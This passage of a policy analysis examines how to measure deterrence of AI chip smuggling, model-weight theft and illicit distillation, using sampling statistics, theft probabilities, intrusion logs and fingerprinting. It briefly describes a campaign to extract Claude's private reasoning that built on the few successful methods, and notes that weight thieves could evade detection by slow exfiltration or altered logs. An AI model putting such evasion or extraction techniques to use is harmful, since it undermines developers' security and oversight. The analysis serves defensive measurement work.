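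This method can go wrong in three ways. First, smugglers usually take whole servers, so verifying all eight chips in 38 servers would require much less travel but would effectively give a sample of 38, not 304. A clean result would then be compatible with up to 7.6 per cent missing. Second, leaving out chips that cannot be verified is just as bad. If BIS ignores 30 such chips among the 299, it could report a clean sample when a tenth of the chips are gone, so it has to count them as missing until somebody finds them. Third, the 50 per cent sensitivity has to hold at smugglers' sites, and an average over honest data centres and crude test dummies could be far too high.

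The sample would be even more useful if it found many missing chips. If 15 of the 299 were missing and the checks were perfect, the missing share would be about 5 per cent, with a range of roughly 3 to 8 per cent. On a list of 400,000 chips, that is about 20,000. If investigators already knew what had happened to 5,000 of them, the detection rate would be 25 per cent. BIS would then have measured the detection rate, which Epoch AI had to borrow from tax evasion.

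None of this measures how much smuggling is deterred, and Feldgoise told Tavenner that the amount of smuggling that location checks would deter is "unknowable". That is probably too pessimistic. BIS could confirm that a large number of chips were in place, randomly divide their owners into two groups and warn one group to expect far more surprise checks. A year later, it would check a random sample of chips from each group. If 2 per cent were missing in the unwarned group and 1 per cent in the warned group, the warning would have roughly halved the losses.

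BIS would need to sample about 2,300 chips per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that size, and more if a few large owners held most of the chips. Smugglers could not shift those purchases to the other group, because the chips were already in place before the warning. They could still get replacements elsewhere, so the experiment would measure how much the threat of a check protects those particular chips. The effect on the total reaching China could be smaller.

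## Whether these methods work for AI model weights

Smuggled chips are valuable because they can train and run AI models. Anyone who stole a finished model's weights could skip the training, which costs billions of dollars for the most powerful models. A thief could also run the model without its developer's safeguards, as ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) points out.

### The law on weights

In January 2025 BIS created the first American export control on model weights, classified as 4E091. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations whose developers keep the weights private, known as closed models. BIS planned to refuse most licences but made an exception for users in 18 friendly countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The control exempted published weights and any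 closed model less powerful than the best published one. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) says BIS did not believe any model had yet reached the threshold.

Developers had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the head of BIS told his officials not to enforce the rule, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The November 2026 rule deleted 4E091 and a provision that had extended it to some weights produced abroad. BIS never enforced the control, so the lack of cases under it is not evidence that it deterred anyone.

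The remaining rules deal with the hardware and help that go into training. In a May 2025 policy statement, BIS (2025) warned that anyone supplying chips to train a model for a Chinese company may need a licence, as may Americans who work on the training, if they know the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The November rule has no such condition, but it applies only from a certain amount of computing power upwards. According to Holland & Knight, it can apply even when a data centre's customer is not Chinese, if that customer trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. It does not cover computing power rented from data centres inside the United States, as National Law Review notes.

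Parts of the rule may also be open to challenge. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was not an export, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) finds it unclear whether BIS has the legal authority for all of the rule.

Stealing weights is a crime even without export controls. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 punishes the theft of trade secrets, with heavier penalties if the thief intends to benefit a foreign government, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes breaking into computers. An analyst who counts only export-control cases would therefore miss most prosecutions for stealing weights.

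### Why the first theft matters most

When someone copies a company's model weights, the company still has them and may not notice the theft, whereas stolen chips would be missing from its stock. The copy leaves over a network without passing through customs, and the thief can duplicate it without limit at almost no cost. Chip brokers have to find customers, which exposes them to middlemen, journalists and informants, but a government that steals weights for its own use has no reason to sell them.

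The harm from chip smuggling grows with quantity, since 1,000 servers can do about ten times as much work as 100. With model weights, the first theft does most of the harm, because a second copy of the same file adds almost nothing. The thief still needs chips to run the model, so chip controls can limit how widely it is used. Stolen weights also become outdated, so each new model is a new target.

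If thieves make n attempts on a model and each has the same independent chance s of success, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − (1 − s)^n

With 20 attempts at a 5 per cent chance each, it is 64 per cent. The table compares deterring some of the attempts with making each one less likely to succeed:

| Change | Attempts | Chance of success per attempt | Chance of at least one theft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
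| None | 20 | 5% | 64% |
| Deter half of the attempts | 10 | 5% | 40% |
| Halve the chance per attempt | 20 | 2.5% | 40% |
| Deter 80% of the attempts | 4 | 5% | 19% |
| Cut the chance per attempt by 80% | 20 | 1% | 18% |

Deterring 80 per cent of attempts achieves much less against a more persistent enemy than it does here, where it looks like a great success and interchangeable with better security. If the enemy would otherwise make 100 attempts, theft is almost certain without deterrence, and deterring 80 of them still leaves a 64 per cent chance of theft.

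The table also assumes that all the attackers are equally good. Suppose instead that 16 of the 20 attempts come from criminals and have a 1 per cent chance of success each, and four come from a foreign intelligence service and have a 20 per cent chance each. The chance of a theft is about 65 per cent, nearly the same as before. Criminals are easier to deter than intelligence officers working from their own country. If the threat of prison deters all 16 criminal attempts, 80 per cent of the total, the chance of a theft falls only to 59 per cent. Halving every attempt's chance of success would instead lower it to 39 per cent.

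Deterring some attempts reduces the risk of theft even less if attempts are not independent. If a laboratory has one flaw that any competent attacker would find, cutting competent attempts from 20 to four does not make theft less likely.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a similar case involving a different kind of copying. A laboratory sent the company more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different way to extract the private reasoning of its Claude models. Claude rejected the vast majority, but the laboratory then built a larger campaign on the few methods that had worked, so the high rejection rate gave little protection.

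### Chip indicators applied to weights

Seizures are useless for measuring the smuggling of model weights, because customs officers never get a chance to intercept the file. Police might find a stolen copy on somebody's computer, but they could not be sure it was the only one.

Prosecutions can still deter people within reach of the courts. An employee thinking of copying his employer's weights has a career to lose and may fear prison, as a chip broker does. But an intelligence officer who never leaves his own country has almost nothing to fear from an American indictment. Delay also matters more for weights than for chips. Charges in the Supermicro case came 29 months after the scheme allegedly began. If charges for stealing weights took that long, the thief might already have used the model for its entire useful life.

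Analysts can learn almost nothing from prices about theft of model weights by governments, which don't sell what they steal. A criminal selling stolen weights would struggle to keep the price up, because his first customer could make copies and undercut him. Analysts can use the premium on a smuggled server to put a limit on the risk that smugglers see, but only if there is a steady trade in goods that the buyer cannot duplicate. There are prices in a related market, where Chinese developers can buy other people's saved conversations with American models. Anthropic believes that SenseTime bought such conversations, according to Xakep's *Anthropic и власти США обвиняют китайские компании в дистилляции ИИ-моделей* (2026). A rise in their price might mean that copying a model through its answers had become harder, but it could also be due to higher demand.

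Dividing known cases by a detection rate also fails when no thefts are known, because the estimated total is zero whether the detection rate is 90 per cent or 1 per cent. An analyst can more usefully estimate the chance that a theft has happened. In the example with 20 attempts at 5 per cent each, suppose that any successful theft has a 25 per cent chance of becoming known. If no theft is known, the analyst should lower the estimated chance that one has happened only from 64 per cent to 54 per cent.

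Looking for gaps between records is more promising, but it requires different records than it does for physical goods, because copying a model's weights leaves the original in the inventory. A developer can compare the amount of data leaving its network with the amount its staff can account for. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which is large enough to stand out if it leaves in one night. A thief could make the transfer harder to notice by sending 10 gigabytes a day for 100 days, or by altering the logs.

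Investigators could also compare how good a model is with what its developer says it spent on training. The American cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI did this in a joint advisory in September 2026, arguing that the Chinese company DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million left out the true cost of data it had taken from American models, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). A strong model with a low declared cost could also result from stolen weights, undeclared chips, incomplete accounts or better engineering. The mismatch is a reason to investigate further, but it does not show which explanation is right.

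### Security tests and intrusion logs

Of these methods, planned tests carry over best to model weights. A developer can hire specialists to try to steal its weights, or a harmless file stored in the same way, and count how often they succeed. It can publish the number of attempts, how far the testers got and whether its staff noticed, without revealing the weaknesses the testers found.

A few unsuccessful test thefts prove very little, however. If 20 independent tests all fail to steal the weights, the 95 per cent upper limit on the chance of success is about 14 per cent per attempt. At that rate, 20 real attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one theft. To show that 20 real attempts have less than a 10 per cent chance, the developer would need 569 tests without a success, and the testers would have to be as skilled as the real attackers. Developers are unlikely to run 569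 serious tests on every model, so experts also have to judge the defences directly.

Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* cites a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level three on the five-level scale of the research organisation RAND. That rating suggests the companies can withstand conventional attacks but not espionage by the most capable states. Anthropic replied that defending against such states needed more investment and cooperation with the government. OpenAI said it used several layers of protection.

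The ratings come from two unnamed people and describe how vulnerable the companies are, not whether anyone has stolen from them. Even so, they suggest that strong defences alone would not explain an absence of known thefts. Either the most capable states have made few serious attempts, or some of their attempts may have succeeded unnoticed.

Intrusion logs can help estimate the number of attempts to steal model weights, whereas attempts to smuggle chips are very hard to count. A more useful count would include only intruders who reached a fixed stage, such as obtaining a working password for the systems that store the weights. A raw count of attacks is of little use because it can include thousands of automated probes by people who aren't looking for model weights.

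Developers can then use security tests to correct the count for unnoticed intrusions. Suppose a developer logs 12 serious intrusions in a year when its staff notice 60 per cent of the testers' attempts, which suggests about 20 real intrusions. The next year it logs nine, but staff notice 90 per cent of the attempts, which suggests about ten. Logged intrusions fell by a quarter, but the real number probably halved. The correction is too small if foreign intelligence services hide better than the testers do.

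Even a real fall in attempts to steal a model's weights may reflect a successful theft rather than deterrence, because a thief who has copied the weights has no reason to steal them again. Chip smuggling has no close parallel, since a broker who gets one shipment through has a reason to send another. The developer would have to check its older logs for signs of a successful theft before attributing the fall to deterrence.

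AI companies can sometimes detect thefts because the attackers use their models. Anthropic found that a Russian espionage group was using Claude to run its operations, and identified more than 20 organisations that the group had targeted. The group had stolen the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system from one victim. Such reports could reveal attempted weight thefts that the victims had missed. But a group that wanted Claude's weights would have good reason not to plan the theft with Claude, and AI companies could not observe a group's use of an open model on its own computers.

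### Fingerprints and incident reports

If a thief releases a product based on stolen weights, the original developer may be able to recognise it. The most direct method is to compare the two sets of weights, since some trace of their origin usually survives further training. This requires access to the suspect's weights. An outsider who can only use the product can ask it thousands of unusual questions and compare its wording with the original model's. A close match on answers that unrelated models seldom give is statistical evidence that the product is based on the original.

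Fingerprints work only on models that investigators can access, so they cannot identify a stolen model that a government keeps inside its own intelligence service.

False matches are another problem when investigators use the method to search many models. Suppose they test 200 models, one of which contains stolen weights, and the test detects a stolen model 90 per cent of the time but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. On average, it will flag 0.9 stolen models and about two legitimate ones, so a match has only about a 31 per cent chance of indicating theft, which would justify an investigation but not a public accusation.

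A model trained on another model's answers may come to answer like it, which makes false matches more likely. A product may also pass on answers from the original model. Anthropic says that Moonshot AI and DeepSeek secretly sent some of their users' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers. An investigator whose test requests were forwarded this way could have found a perfect match, although nobody had stolen Claude's weights. Comparing the weights themselves would avoid both kinds of false match.

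Incident reports can reveal a breach even if the thief releases nothing. The AI infrastructure company Fireworks discovered a breach on 6 October 2026, and later that month intruders reached its development machines through an outside cloud provider. In its notice of 9 November, the company said the intruders had accessed datasets and "other AI-related data" (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

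That phrase leaves unclear whether the intruders took any weights. A report would be much more useful for measurement if it recorded whether intruders reached the weights, how much data left, and how long the intruders were inside. It would still cover only breaches that the company noticed.

### Imitation as a substitute for theft

A company can also reproduce some of an American model's abilities without obtaining its weights, by training its own model on the American model's answers. Developers call this distillation and often do it with their own models. It becomes illicit when a company gets the answers through fake accounts and against the provider's terms.

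The published counts are very large:

| Who sent the requests | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax | Up to February 2026 | Over 16 million | Fortune |
| Alibaba | April–June 2026 | 28.8 million | Tom's Hardware |
| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | Over 151 million | Anthropic |
| Moonshot AI | May–July 2026 | Over 23 million | Xakep |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Xakep |

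All of these counts come from Anthropic, via Fortune (2026), Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026) and Xakep for four of the rows. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, but it is the only party outside them with access to the logs. The September advisory supports the general picture. In it, the three agencies accused six Chinese companies of taking billions of tokens (the pieces of text that models process) from several American developers since late 2024. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), the agencies judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, and a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development.

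The two Alibaba counts show how far detection can lag behind the activity. Traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, so at most 93 million of the 151 million exchanges took place in July, and at least 58 million in May and June. If the earlier count ran to the end of June, it missed at least half of the traffic in the period it covered. An analyst who compared the two totals without accounting for the missed traffic would have greatly overestimated the campaign's growth.

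Imitation is much easier to measure than theft, because it takes many requests, and they all pass through the provider's computers. The harm grows with the number of requests, as it does with the number of smuggled chips, so ideas like displacement and the detection rate still apply. For example, when Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group, so a count of banned accounts would have made the ban look more successful than it was.

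Imitation can also make theft look deterred, much as a good lawful deal can keep a broker out of smuggling whether or not he fears punishment. Suppose stolen weights would be worth $500 million to a company that expects punishment and sanctions to cost it $100 million on average. If imitation is worth $450 million, the company imitates because theft is risky. If imitation is worth $600 million, it would imitate even if theft were safe. In either case, the victim would find no attempted theft in its logs.

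Imitation is plausibly attractive enough for this to matter. Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, warned in April 2026 that it let foreign developers release models that appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The word "appeared" matters because an imitation may do well on tests and still be worse at unfamiliar work. The worse it is at such work, the more reason a company or government has to want the real weights.

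One way to separate deterrence from substitution is to see whether attempts to steal weights increase when imitation becomes harder. Anthropic reports no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. This is weak evidence of deterrence, because outsiders had little opportunity to try. But if thieves have left public models' weights alone because imitation is easy, intrusion logs should show serious theft attempts more often for the restricted models. Mythos models may also attract more thieves because they are more capable, so the best comparison would follow a single model before and after its developer restricted access to it.
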